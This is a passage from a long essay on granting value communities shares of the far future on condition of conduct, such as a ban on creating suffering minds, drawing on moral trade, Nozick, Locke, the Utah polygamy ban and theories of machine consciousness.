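# Granting value systems a share of the future on condition of conduct, instead of excluding them

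## What a conditional share is and what problem it addresses

A conditional share is a grant of resources that a group may use as it likes, as long as it does not commit certain acts. The idea concerns the very long-term future, when people or their successors may settle other stars and will have to decide who gets which. The claimants will disagree about what the resources are for, and some will want to do things that the rest find abhorrent. Under a conditional share, such a group still gets its part of the future, on condition that it does not do those things.

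Suppose a religious community asks for a star system. It wants to build temples and gardens there, raise children and study its scriptures for a few million years. It also believes that the wicked deserve torment, and it plans to inflict it by running a simulated hell, a computation containing minds that suffer for as long as it runs. Its other plans are harmless, and some are admirable.

A group's *value system* consists of the aims and principles that determine what it wants resources for. A *value community* is a group that holds a value system and might receive a share. Its members could be humans, digital minds or other kinds of agents. The *grantor* is the body or coalition that allocates shares and sets their terms.

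The grantor can choose *exclusion*, which means denying a community any share because of its aims. This keeps the hell out of that star system, but it also prevents the temples, the gardens and the children, and members who would have given up the hell to have the rest lose as much as members who would not. The grantor can also hand over the star system without conditions, but then nothing protects the simulated minds from torment.

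The grantor can instead attach a *conduct condition*, a ban on specified acts that holds whatever the community believes or wants. Here the ban would cover the creation of *suffering minds*, meaning beings, biological or digital, whose experience is bad for them to the degree that the condition forbids. The condition fails if nobody enforces it, because the community then runs its hell anyway while the grantor believes it has prevented it. It also fails if the ban is too wide. For example, if it forbids all simulated minds and the community's own members live as simulations, the community receives a star system it has no use for. *Exclusion in disguise* is a condition that is worded as a ban on acts but leaves a community little or nothing it values.

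A simple ratio keeps track of the second danger. Let V stand for how good an outcome is by the community's own standards. Its *residual share* is

r = (V with the ban − V with no share) / (V with an unrestricted share − V with no share).

For the temple builders r might be 0.95. For a sect that wants the star only to power the hell, r is close to zero, and a conduct condition offers it almost nothing that exclusion does not. (Both figures are only illustrations.)

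### Why a grantor would bargain at all

A conditional share may leave both sides better off by their own standards. The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as any exchange made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals do not matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for a large gain on the issue they care about most. Trade can work even between people who are flatly opposed on an issue. Ord imagines a defender of gun rights and a supporter of gun control, each about to give $1,000 to rival campaigns that would cancel out. Both would consider it better to send the combined $2,000 to Oxfam.

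Ord draws the general case as a graph in which each available option is a point and the axes show its worth to each of the two parties. One point is the default, which is what happens without a deal, and the parties can freely agree only on options that both rank above it. In the star system example, whether the community would accept a condition depends largely on the default. If it gets nothing without an agreement, any condition with r above zero improves its position, so it will accept almost any such condition. If it already has a right to the star system, the same ban is a loss, and the grantor has to offer something in return, perhaps a second system. Ord's graph takes the default as given, but a grantor that also controls the default can make a very harsh condition look like a voluntary bargain. This is one reason to measure r from the unrestricted share as well as from nothing.

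Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping to his diet when she isn't there, which Ord calls factual trust. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust and thinks is much harder to secure. Someone indifferent to animals might even start eating meat in the hope that others will offer him something to stop. A community could likewise announce plans for a simulated hell it never much wanted, which would be a step towards extortion. Ord adds that a moral trade can make the world worse in the view of people who took no part in it. In a bargain about a simulated hell, the mind inside the simulation takes no part, though it has more at stake than those who do.

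Ord doubts that the gains could match those of ordinary trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are more hopeful about the far future, because groups with different values may want different things. Some will care about our solar system, while others will be indifferent to location. Some will want habitable rocky planets, some will want their goods soon, and some will tolerate more risk. If most people want a recognisably human utopia and a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each gets nearly all it could hope for. Groups can also share the same resources through a "hybrid good". For example, people who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could together create beings that are both blissful and wise.

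Moorhouse and MacAskill set out limits to this optimism. Some value systems are linear, meaning that twice the resources produce twice the value and their holders never have enough. If the holders of two such systems each want matter arranged in their own exact way, they have little to offer each other. Having similar values doesn't help either, since two worshippers of rival gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a majority could ban goods that it cares little about but a minority values highly. A conduct condition is a ban of this form, so it needs a better justification than the grantor's distaste.

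The same essay offers a justification. On many moral views, bad things weigh more than good things or take fewer resources to produce, so spending a small fraction of all resources on terrible things can cancel most of the value of the rest. Forethought makes this point about threats that someone carries out, but the same reasoning applies to a hell that someone runs for religious reasons.

### What a division might look like

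The online essay *Stratified Utopia* gives the most detailed picture of a divided cosmos. It distinguishes "mundane" values, which concern the here and now and can be satisfied with a human-sized quantity of goods, from "exotic" values, which grow with resources and do not depend on place or time. In this picture, mundane values get Earth and its surroundings, exotic values get the distant galaxies, and the shells of space in between become increasingly strange. Level 0 is the present world without its atrocities, level 3 has material abundance, level 6 consists of virtual worlds whose inhabitants still have human psychology, and level 9 may contain no minds at all.

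A footnote gives the bargaining argument in numbers. Let x and y be the fractions of near and distant resources that go to exotic values, and let each side value its favourite kind a hundred times as much as the other kind:

- mundane utility = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)
- exotic utility = x + 100y

An even split of everything gives each side 50.5. Giving all the near resources to mundane values and all the distant ones to exotic values gives each side 100. This second division is also the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule under which the product of the two sides' gains is as large as possible. The author puts the chance of anything like it at about 5 percent, found by multiplying guesses for the probabilities of four premises. The least likely premise, at 30 percent, is that the allocation would last.

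*Stratified Utopia* relies on distance to separate conflicting value systems, but for anyone who thinks torment is bad wherever it happens, a simulated hell ten billion light-years away is as bad as one next door. A commenter under the essay objected that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative", meaning that each side regards the other's as a horror and would make sacrifices to prevent it. The author replied that such conflicts are rare among the values people actually hold, but conceded having no good answer for a value system that wants no suffering on Earth. The essay's appendix on "stratified dystopia" has the same shells with simulated hells at levels 5 to 7, so arranging the shells by distance doesn't prevent such hells. The essay also calls for firewalls that stop information from flowing inwards, so that life near Earth stays ordinary, but people in the inner shells would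 then never learn what the outer ones were doing.

### Common rules and the right to leave

Political philosophers have long designed societies made up of unlike communities, and their usual safeguard is the right of exit. Robert Nozick explores this right through a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person imagines a world to live in and fills it with inhabitants, who may be beings that never existed before. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power, and can stay or leave for a world of its own imagining. Nozick calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an "association", and one that some of them may not leave an "east-berlin". If a hell were an association, its inhabitants would leave at once. Nobody could last as absolute monarch of an association either, because the subjects would prefer the same world without the monarch and would go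 there.

In the real version, communities take the place of worlds. A common framework enforces peace among them and protects each person's freedom to enter and leave, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Some people, whom Nozick calls imperialistic utopians, would force everyone into one pattern of life. The framework allows their communities so long as they do not act on their imperial ambitions, as Ralf Bader shows in *The framework for utopia*, correcting critics who have often read Nozick as outlawing them. This rule is in effect a conduct condition, though it mainly governs what a community does to outsiders, whereas the hell happens inside a community.

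Chandran Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. He pictures that society as a sea with many islands, each of which may govern itself as illiberally as its members will tolerate. It has no supreme authority to impose a common view of justice. Apart from bans on slavery and physical coercion, a dissenter's protection is her freedom to leave. Kukathas accepts that this leaves many vulnerable people, "and particularly children, at the mercy of their groups" (quoted in Baccarini and Perhat 2021, *Living According to Conscience*). He also thinks Nozick's state does too much. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, he objects that a state that guarantees exit has to take on further decisions, and that its taxes could choke off communities with little surplus.

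The blogger Scott Alexander takes the opposite approach in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). His islands have a central body, UniGov, that forbids war, stops pollution from crossing borders and prevents communities from broadcasting at others that do not want to listen. Above all, it protects people's ability to leave. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and UniGov destroys any community that tries to prevent this. Alexander admits that this is "not nearly enough" for children, who may be too young to know that they can leave, or may have learned to think they are wicked for wanting to. So UniGov also regulates child-rearing and sends a teacher into every community to tell each child what other communities exist and how to reach the embassy.

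### Minds with no way out

Exit is a weaker safeguard than it looks, even for adults. Baccarini and Perhat describe Meliha, who hates her life in a closed community. Nobody forces her to stay, but she has never heard of anywhere else. Even if she were told, she would still face a journey that would probably kill her and an outside world for which she has no skills. They conclude that real freedom to leave requires information, the ability to use it and somewhere decent to go. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (2010), Sigal Ben-Porath similarly wants exit rights to come with paths into the wider society. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2003), a review in *Policy* of Kukathas's book, argues for tolerating illiberal groups but having the state step in for children and others who cannot make an informed choice.

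A mind inside a simulation is worse off than Meliha in every one of these respects. Its makers control what it perceives, so it can find an embassy or meet a teacher only if they put one there. It has no body that anyone could airlift and no relatives outside who might ask after it. Its makers may also have chosen its preferences. In Nozick's thought experiment, a creator may not specify the inhabitants' preferences, since otherwise anyone could make a world stable by filling it with creatures that like it, but a designer of digital minds can do that. Bader points out that the argument for the framework doesn't rule out brainwashing, because it depends only on whether people now prefer their own community. Nozick also gives the power to leave only to "rational" creatures, meaning those with whatever properties confer full human rights, so a simulated animal in agony might not have it.

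Requiring every simulation to contain a working exit would help some minds, but this is also a condition on conduct, and an outsider would have to look inside the simulation to learn whether the exit worked. For other minds, the protection has to restrict creating them in the first place, because afterwards the victims may be unable to leave or complain, or even to want to.

This is a reason to settle the ban before anyone receives a share. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes something close to that. It cites as a warning the treaty by which Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return, without maps or agreement that he had found a new continent. The author fears that rapid progress in AI could push powerful groups into dividing the long-term future just as hastily, and suggests that they first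 agree on a floor, a set of outcomes to rule out whatever else happens. The four candidates are immortal sadistic dictators, forcing someone to live forever, a stagnant monoculture everywhere, and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering.

The last of these matters most here, because a mind built to deny its pain would fool any inspector who relied on asking it. The proposal is weakest on consent. The post expresses hope for near-universal agreement but concedes that its examples may be less obvious than they seem, and the community in our case would presumably not agree to a floor that forbids its hell. Others would be imposing the floor on that community in exchange for a star system, and the grantor has to be able to defend it as an imposed term.

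### What the grantor has to settle

The questions come in a natural order, since a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. Can a grantor forbid an act and sincerely leave alone the belief that calls for it?
2. Which acts does the condition forbid, and how bad must an experience be before its bearer counts as a suffering mind?
3. What can the grantor offer a community for which suffering is the central aim?
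4. Is r high enough for the share to be a real one, or is this exclusion in disguise?
5. Who would notice a violation many light-years away, and who would stop it? The likeliest candidate is an *embedded monitor*, a verification and enforcement system that travels with the community and acts on the spot.
6. Can the community prove that it complies without revealing everything it does? It might use *attestation*, a signed report from hardware stating which program it is running, or a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Both run into the *completeness problem*, the difficulty of showing that the computation a community declares is all the computation it does.
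7. How far may inspectors look into the community's simulations, some of which may be its members' private lives?
8. What does the community stand to lose? It could post a *bond*, assets that it forfeits if the monitor finds a breach.
9. How can the condition stay in force for millions of years and still be open to correction if it turns out to be mistaken?
10. Given honest answers to all of these, does the conditional share beat exclusion on one side and an unrestricted grant on the other?

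## Tolerating beliefs while forbidding acts: Locke and the case of Utah

Can a grantor forbid the simulated hell and still leave the community free to believe that the wicked deserve one? This is an old question about religion. Mark Goldie's *Locke on Religious Toleration* describes the view, held by many Christians in seventeenth-century Europe, that a ruler guided by pastors had a duty to suppress false belief itself by punishing it. Augustine had found authority for this in Jesus's words "compel them to come in".

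The English philosopher John Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that governments exist to protect people's lives and possessions and have no authority over their souls. He reasoned that people cannot choose what they believe, so a law that commands belief only makes them pretend. He added that rulers don't know the way to heaven any better than their subjects do. If the ruler of Geneva may root out idolaters, another ruler may root out Calvinists by the same right, since every prince's religion "is orthodox to himself".

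### The calf and the infant

Locke lets a ruler forbid in worship only what the law forbids in ordinary life. The magistrate may stop a congregation from sacrificing infants, because killing infants is unlawful in any private house. But Meliboeus may kill his own calf at home and burn any part of it he likes, so he may do the same in church. If a cattle plague has destroyed the herds, the magistrate may ban all slaughter of calves for a while. This also stops the sacrifices, but the purpose of the ban is to protect the supply of cattle, not to suppress the ritual. Locke adds that a magistrate must take care not to oppress a church "under pretence of public good".

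Under Locke's test, a grantor could forbid everyone to create suffering minds, whether for punishment, research or entertainment, and this rule would cover the simulated hell. The grantor could not forbid the temple builders to simulate damnation while letting a games company torment its characters. A ban also fails the test if the grantor would refuse to live under it.

A ban can pass the test and still do serious harm. A sect that had to sacrifice a calf every week would suffer badly under the plague law, even though nobody intended to harm it. Modern courts have had to devise further tests for general laws that burden one religion more than others.

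Locke says that killing the calf injures nobody, which is true only if the calf itself doesn't count. Victoria, the vegetarian in Ord's example of moral trade, would say that it does. To apply Locke's test, we must first decide who can be injured, and the temple builders might sincerely say that their simulated sinners cannot be.

### Locke's exceptions

Locke denied toleration to atheists, because he thought promises and oaths "can have no hold upon an atheist". He also denied it to any church whose members, by joining, put themselves under the protection of another prince. His example is a Muslim who lives under a Christian ruler but owes blind obedience to the Mufti of Constantinople, who in turn obeys the Ottoman emperor. Locke also excluded people who teach that promises to heretics need not be kept, and people who will not teach toleration. He suspected such groups of asking for toleration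 only until they were strong enough to seize the government.

The atheist in this argument has injured no one, but Locke treats a belief, or the lack of one, as evidence of what a person will do later, so belief again becomes a ground for exclusion. He was wrong about atheists, who keep promises like other people. But his reasoning will appeal to any grantor that has to rely on a community's word. A grantor that can check what the community does has much less need to ask what its members believe. The suspicion that a group is biding its time is harder to answer, because detecting a violation is of little use once the group can ignore the consequences.

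### Utah and the forbidden marriage

The United States tried something close to a conditional share in the nineteenth century. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormons, taught that God had commanded plural marriage, the marriage of one man to several women. *The History of Polygamy* (Embry 1994) recounts that the church preached it openly from 1852, though most members never practised it. In 1880, 40 percent of families in the town of St. George practised it, compared with only 5 percent in South Weber. Utah's people wanted statehood, but it was still a territory, so the federal government had great control over its affairs. Congress outlawed plural marriage in the territories in 1862 but, with the Civil War under way, did not enforce the law.

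To test that law, George Reynolds, private secretary to the church's president Brigham Young, agreed to stand trial. He asked the judge to tell the jury to acquit him if he had married a second wife out of religious duty. In *Reynolds v. United States* (1879), Chief Justice Waite rejected this defence for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court. He took the distinction between belief and action from Thomas Jefferson, who had written that the powers of government "reach actions only, and not opinions". Waite reasoned that if religious duty excused a crime, every citizen could become "a law unto himself". He thought nobody would doubt that a government may stop a human sacrifice, or stop a widow from burning herself on her husband's funeral pyre.

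So far this argument matches Locke's example of infant sacrifice. But plural marriage does not kill anyone, and Waite's case against the practice itself was weaker. He wrote that it had "always been odious" to the nations of northern and western Europe, and cited a professor's theory that it leads to despotism. The first point is a long-standing distaste, and the second is a conjecture about politics. Locke had denied that a magistrate may punish something merely for being a sin, and he would have asked whom plural marriage injured. There were serious answers about the position of wives and children. A grantor who relies on the distinction between belief and action still has to give such answers, because the distinction settles what a law may reach but not which acts deserve a ban.

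### From acts to membership

Congress passed a stronger law in 1882. According to the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *Text of the 1882 Edmunds Act*, a man faced up to five years in prison for marrying a second wife and up to six months for living with more than one woman. The cohabitation charge mattered more in practice because, as Embry explains, prosecutors no longer had to prove that a wedding had taken place. To make the ban enforceable, Congress had extended it beyond weddings, which people could hide, to living arrangements that neighbours could see.

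The Edmunds Act also barred polygamists from voting and holding public office. A board of five commissioners would run Utah's elections, but the law forbade them to turn voters away for their opinions on polygamy. In a polygamy trial, however, the court could reject a juror merely for believing that plural marriage was right. This had a practical reason, since such a juror might never convict, but Locke applied the same kind of reasoning to atheists.

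More than 1,300 men went to prison under the act, according to the Washington County Historical Society's *Edmunds Act*. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' own account, *The Manifesto and the End of Plural Marriage* (2016), describes husbands moving from house to house to avoid arrest, pregnant wives hiding to avoid having to testify, and children living under false names. Between 1885 and 1889 most of the apostles, who form one of the church's governing councils, were in hiding or in prison. The pressure also strengthened many people's resolve. George Q. Cannon, one of the church's highest leaders, wrote of his five months in the penitentiary that his cell had "seemed a heavenly place".

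In 1887 the U.S. Congress acted against the Mormon church itself. The Edmunds-Tucker Act dissolved the church as a corporation and directed the attorney general to seize property it held beyond the legal limit, except buildings used only for worship. The act also required every man in Utah who wanted to vote to swear that he would obey the laws against polygamy and not advise anyone to break them. A believer in plural marriage could honestly take that oath, since it covered only conduct. Other provisions had little to do with conduct. The act took the vote from all women in Utah, including those who were not plural wives or Latter-day Saints. It also dissolved the fund that brought converts from Europe and ordered a count of the Mormon teachers in the schools.

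Idaho went further. According to the University of Idaho Library's *Idaho Test Oath* (2021), Republicans there passed an oath in 1884 to take the vote from a quarter of the electorate. The territory's law denied the vote to polygamists, people who encouraged polygamy, and even anyone who belonged to an organisation that taught it. In 1889 Idaho arrested Samuel Davis, a Latter-day Saint, for trying to vote, and a court fined and jailed him.

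The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Davis's conviction in 1890. Justice Field argued that anyone who teaches or counsels a crime helps commit it, so a legislature may make the teaching a crime too. In *Davis v. Beason*, their edited version of the opinion, Howard Gillman, Mark Graber and Keith Whittington ask whether Davis was punished for a crime or for belonging to a sect, and why Field did not separate the two. Field's argument does not cover membership alone, since a person can belong to a church without advising anyone to take a second wife. Edward Leo Lyman, in *Manifesto (Plural Marriage)*, calls the decision the most crucial development of the period, because the Idaho law applied even to members who had one wife or none and only believed the doctrine.

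Idaho's next step is even harder to defend as a ban on acts. After the church had renounced polygamy, a Latter-day Saint could say that his church no longer taught it. But the new state's first legislature had added a clause requiring voters to swear that they had not belonged, at any time since January 1, 1888, to an organisation that did. The newspaper report *Unconstitutional* describes a district judge striking the law down, and another, *The Idaho Test Oath*, describes the state supreme court unanimously upholding it. A man who had never broken the marriage laws, and whose church now told him not to, still could not vote, whatever he did.

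### The Manifesto and statehood

In May 1890 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the winding up of the church corporation, ending the last hope of legal relief. That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, issued the Manifesto, in which he declared that he would submit to the laws against plural marriage and use his influence to have members do the same. He did not say that plural marriage was wrong. He wrote in his journal that he was acting for the "Temporal Salvation of the Church", and later told members that God had shown him what would happen if they continued the practice, including the loss of all their temples.

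A conduct condition requires a promise of this kind. Most members had never taken up the practice they promised to give up, and they kept their temples, their farms and the rest of their religion. Measured against an unrestricted share, r was probably high for a monogamous family and much lower for a woman who might lose her household. It is harder to call the bargain voluntary, because the federal government had set the default by jailing the church's leaders and seizing its property, and then offered to stop.

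The rewards came in stages. Mormonr recounts that the church-controlled People's Party dissolved in 1891 and Utah's voters joined the national parties. President Harrison granted an amnesty in 1893, and later that year Congress authorised the use of seized money and personal property for the church's charitable purposes. In 1894 Congress passed the Enabling Act, which set the terms of statehood. Utah's constitution had to guarantee "perfect toleration of religious sentiment" and, in the same sentence, prohibit plural marriage forever. Utah could not repeal either part without the consent of the United States.

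Latter-day Saints held 79 seats, a large majority, in the convention that wrote the constitution, according to the Utah State Archives' *Utah's Road to Statehood*. They adopted the clause, and Utah became a state in 1896. Its wording is still in the Utah Legislature's *Utah Constitution*. Congress later demanded similar clauses from Oklahoma, New Mexico and Arizona, as Light Planet notes.

### How well the ban held

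On October 10, 1890, four days after the church's conference accepted the Manifesto, the apostle John W. Taylor married a third wife at night in a carriage driving around a Salt Lake City park. B. Carmon Hardy's *Solemn Covenant* (1992) recounts the wedding and documents about 220 plural marriages between 1890 and 1904. Other counts differ widely. According to *LDS Church Authority and New Plural Marriages*, an article in *Dialogue*, church leaders spoke in 1907 of a "few" cases, the hostile *Salt Lake Tribune* estimated about 2,000 in 1910, and the historian Kenneth Cannon charted 150 in 1983. The church's account cites an incomplete ledger of 315 marriages performed outside its temples, of which 25 were plural. Hardy's list is the most useful because it rests on individual cases, though it must also be missing secret marriages.

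The Manifesto's wording left room for some of this, because Woodruff had promised to obey the laws of the United States and 18 of the 25 plural marriages in the ledger took place in Mexico. But *LDS Church Authority and New Plural Marriages, 1890-1904* points out that polygamy was illegal in Mexico as well. Officials there had agreed to leave discreet husbands alone unless a wife complained. Ken Driggs's *Twentieth Century Polygamy and Fundamentalist Mormons in Southern Utah* explains that after Utah became a state in 1896, the federal laws no longer applied, the state enforced its own ban less strictly, and members gradually began to enter new plural marriages. By granting statehood, the federal government had given up much of its power to punish violations, which is one argument for holding back part of a reward so that a violator still has something to lose.

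Meanwhile, over thirteen and a half years, the church's highest leaders published 24 denials that new plural marriages were taking place. Some of those who misled outsiders thought they were right to do so. In 1886 the church-owned *Deseret Evening News* had argued that people under a sacred duty of secrecy could denounce a true disclosure as false. Locke's fear about promises to unbelievers had some basis here. But his remedy would have excluded the whole church, including the majority who had nothing to hide.

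The federal government kept one form of leverage over Utah after statehood, because each house of Congress could refuse to seat the people Utah elected. The House of Representatives turned away B. H. Roberts, who had three wives, after a petition with 7 million signatures. Utah sent the apostle Reed Smoot to the Senate in 1903. He had only one wife, but senators spent four years considering whether he could be loyal to the country's laws. In March 1904 they called the church's president, Joseph F. Smith, who admitted that he had continued to live with his wives and have children with them, and said it would be dishonourable to abandon them. He also testified that the church had neither approved nor known of any new plural marriage since the Manifesto. That claim is hard to reconcile with the church's later admission that for a time such marriages needed the approval of one of its three highest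 leaders.

A month later Smith announced what historians call the Second Manifesto, under which anyone who performed or entered a new plural marriage faced excommunication. The majority of the Senate committee still called the original Manifesto a deception in its 1906 report, but the church had begun to enforce its rule. Taylor and another apostle, Matthias Cowley, lost their places in the governing council, and the church later excommunicated Taylor. In 1909 a committee of apostles began investigating other cases. *Plural Marriage* (2018) therefore dates the real end of the practice to between 1904 and 1911. Enforcement was awkward even then, and one local leader excommunicated a man in 1911 for taking plural wives although the leader's own sister had entered a plural marriage ten years earlier.

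### Reading the case as a precedent

After about twenty years, the ban mostly held. It seems to have held best once the church enforced it, because church councils could learn about marriages that federal marshals would never have heard of. The councils acted after outsiders had made the violations public and damaging. Some people who would not give up polygamy left or were expelled, and Embry describes groups of them that still practised it in the 1990s. A grantor that looked only at the main church would have missed them.

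It is much less clear that a ban on acts alone would have been enough. Lyman gives the greatest weight to *Davis v. Beason*, which was about membership. The church's account stresses the danger to the temples, and Embry mentions a still harsher bill that the church helped to defeat by promising to end polygamy. These pressures came within a few years of each other, and nobody tried seriously enforcing a ban on acts alone. The record from Utah therefore can't settle whether the belief tests were unnecessary cruelty, as a defender of conditional shares could argue, or were what made the church give up polygamy, as a critic could.

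The ban also changed what the community believed. In 1890 many leaders thought they had only suspended plural marriage. Today the church teaches that marriage between one man and one woman is God's standard unless God declares otherwise. By the church's own account, a shift towards monogamy was under way before 1904, so force was probably not the only cause. Even so, a grantor that promises to leave beliefs alone should expect a long ban to alter them, since children grow up without the practice and their teachers find reasons for its absence. This makes r harder to interpret, because a share that a believer in 1880 would have thought badly damaged might seem complete to that believer's grandchildren.

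Distance is the most obvious difference between Utah and a remote star system. Utah was a territory inside a far stronger country, which had marshals and judges living there and a legislature that could summon the head of the church to a hearing. The people affected by plural marriage could also speak. Wives could complain or testify, neighbours could see who lived in which house, and children were evidence of the marriages. Some plural wives greeted the Manifesto with relief and others with dread, and senators could have asked both groups about it. No outsider lives close enough to see what happens to the minds in a simulated hell, and their makers decide whether anyone outside ever hears from them.

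## Defining the forbidden act

When Congress banned plural marriage in Utah, everyone already knew what a marriage was. A grantor that writes "do not create suffering minds" can't rely on similar agreement about what the words mean. Suppose an inspector in the temple builders' star system finds a program in which a figure burns and screams. Before she can call it a breach, she has to know whether the figure experiences anything, whether the experience is bad enough to count, whether consent or a later reward excuses it, and whether the community caused it or only failed to stop it. If the rule leaves these points open, each inspector will decide them for herself.

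### Which systems are minds

The most developed method for the first question comes from neuroscience. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew 14 "indicators" from several theories of consciousness. These are properties that make an AI system more likely to be conscious. Global workspace theory, for example, ties consciousness to a shared store of information that broadcasts its contents to the rest of the system. Higher-order theories tie it to a system's awareness of its own states. The method assumes computational functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the hardware. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), the team found no existing system with more than a few of the indicators, but thought engineers could build most of them with the techniques of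 the time. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin, Long and colleagues used the indicators to inform degrees of belief about whether particular systems are conscious.

An inspector cannot enforce a rule based on the probability that a program is conscious unless the rule sets a threshold. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) also points out that theories of consciousness sometimes give contradictory markers, and that biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness comes from non-computational features of living things, would rule out consciousness in current AI systems. A community that sincerely held this view would see no more harm in its simulated hell than in a painting of one. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) traces part of the conflict between theories to the level of detail at which each describes a system. A coarse description fits more systems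 than a fine one, so the choice of theory determines how many programs the ban covers.

Measuring the indicators is hard too. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) turned three families of theory into measurements on artificial agents. One was "ignition", a sudden jump in the activity of a workspace. Another adapted a measure of how integrated a brain's activity is, but its readings could be the opposite of what the theory predicts. The paper therefore treats that measure as a fallible probe and doesn't count a high score as confirmation.

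A grantor could set a probability threshold without choosing a theory of consciousness. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes one tool for this, the Digital Consciousness Model, which combines several theories without endorsing any of them. The rule might protect any system to which an agreed model assigns at least, say, a 1 percent chance of being conscious. A lower threshold protects more minds but also forbids more harmless programs. Both sides should know the threshold before the community leaves, so that neither can switch to a more convenient theory later.

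### How much suffering is too much

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has tried to say what suffering requires in any kind of system. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, gives four necessary conditions:

1. The system is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a pain as its own.
3. Some of the states in that model are negative, meaning that the system wants them to end.
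4. The model is "transparent". The system cannot experience it as a model, and so cannot step back from the pain.

If each of Metzinger's four conditions is necessary for suffering, an inspector can clear a program by showing that one is missing, even though Metzinger doesn't claim that the four together are enough. But this is safe only if the theory is right. If pain can occur without any sense of self, a rule built on the second condition would permit a community to fill its star system with such pain.

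To measure suffering, Metzinger suggests counting the moments in which a negative state enters a transparent self-model, though he accepts that intensity also matters. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that a faster computer fits the same experience into less time. A simulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain fits nearly three years of torment into a day. The rule therefore has to count each copy separately and measure duration as the victim experiences it.

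The limit on suffering cannot be zero, because the temple builders' children will scrape their knees and grieve for their grandparents, so a ban on all suffering would forbid the community to have children. A more lenient test would allow any life that contains more joy than suffering, but Metzinger assumes that almost all conscious human beings experience more suffering than joy over a lifetime. If he is right, this test would forbid nearly every human birth. It is also too weak in other cases, since it would allow a decade of torture in a long enough happy life.

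A cap on the severity of any single episode would rule out the decade of torture. The grantor could base the cap on what its own laws allow people to do to children and animals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar comparison for limited harms to computer characters, though they expect fewer exceptions for digital minds because a designer can often reach the same goal without suffering. The comparison gives little guidance for very strange minds. Shulman and Bostrom write in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that biological minds occupy a small corner of the space of possible minds, and Metzinger thinks a machine might feel damage in a way that no human could imagine.

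### Excuses and omissions

An adult member of the community who vows to fast for a month or walk barefoot to a distant shrine, and who can give up the vow at any time, has a good claim to be left alone. But a mind that the community creates in order to punish it cannot consent before it exists, and its makers can design it to approve afterwards. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that consent is not reliably sufficient, and that we should avoid making minds that will probably be miserable, even if they would endorse having been made. The rule could accept consent only from someone who existed before the suffering began and can end it at will.

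The ban needs an exception for treatment, because surgery hurts and repairing a damaged digital mind might too. The temple builders could then argue that torment reforms the sinner. But they created both the sinner and the sinner's faults, so the exception should not cover faults that a community creates in order to treat them.

Bostrom and Shulman think people may owe AI systems compensation for restrictions that public safety requires, and suggest saving early systems so that they can benefit later. Here the compensation is for a burden that someone had a pressing reason to impose. If compensation could excuse any burden, the community could run its hell for a thousand years and then give every inhabitant two thousand years of paradise. Compensation makes more sense as something a violator owes on top of any other penalty.

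The rule also has to say who counts as a creator. Bostrom and Shulman place obligations on the original developer of an AI and on whoever causes a particular copy to exist, so a community could not excuse itself by saying it had bought its hell from someone else. Minds that nobody meant to create are a harder case. The AI theorist Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates*, warns that an AI trying to predict people may model them in such detail that the models are themselves people. The AI might make trillions of these models and delete each one when its prediction fails. Bostrom and Shulman call the abuse of minds inside another mind's thoughts "mind crime", and think regulation may have to cover it. They would let a well-off digital actor play a character in pain, as human actors do, but not if playing the part creates an inner character who really suffers.

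Metzinger's proposed ban, discussed below, covers research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. The word "knowingly" is useful because with it the ban applies to a reckless community but not to one that took reasonable care. A much wider rule, which held people responsible for any suffering they could have prevented, would also apply to the grantor, since handing over a star system allows whatever happens there. A narrower duty would require the community to end severe suffering on hardware it controls once it has reason to suspect that such suffering is occurring.

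A clause that combined these choices might read:

> No holder of a share may cause severe suffering in any system that has at least a 1 percent chance of being conscious, knowingly risk causing it, or let it continue on hardware they control once they have reason to suspect it. Necessary treatment is a defence, as is the consent of a person who existed beforehand and can stop at any time. Later compensation is not a defence.

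### Banning the outcome

This clause forbids the outcome that matters, severe suffering. It therefore covers technology that nobody has invented yet and leaves the community free to build anything that doesn't cause such suffering. Its weakness is that somebody has to detect the suffering, probably after it has started.

The easiest way is to watch how the minds behave and ask them how they are. This is much better evidence about animals than about machines, because when an injured dog whimpers, we can rely on the biology it shares with us. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* sets out the objection that AI systems lack this shared background and may be especially good at producing the right outputs without having the capacity being tested. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use inference to the best explanation in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against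 Robot Consciousness*. If a designer built a robot to resemble a conscious being, the design alone may explain the resemblance.

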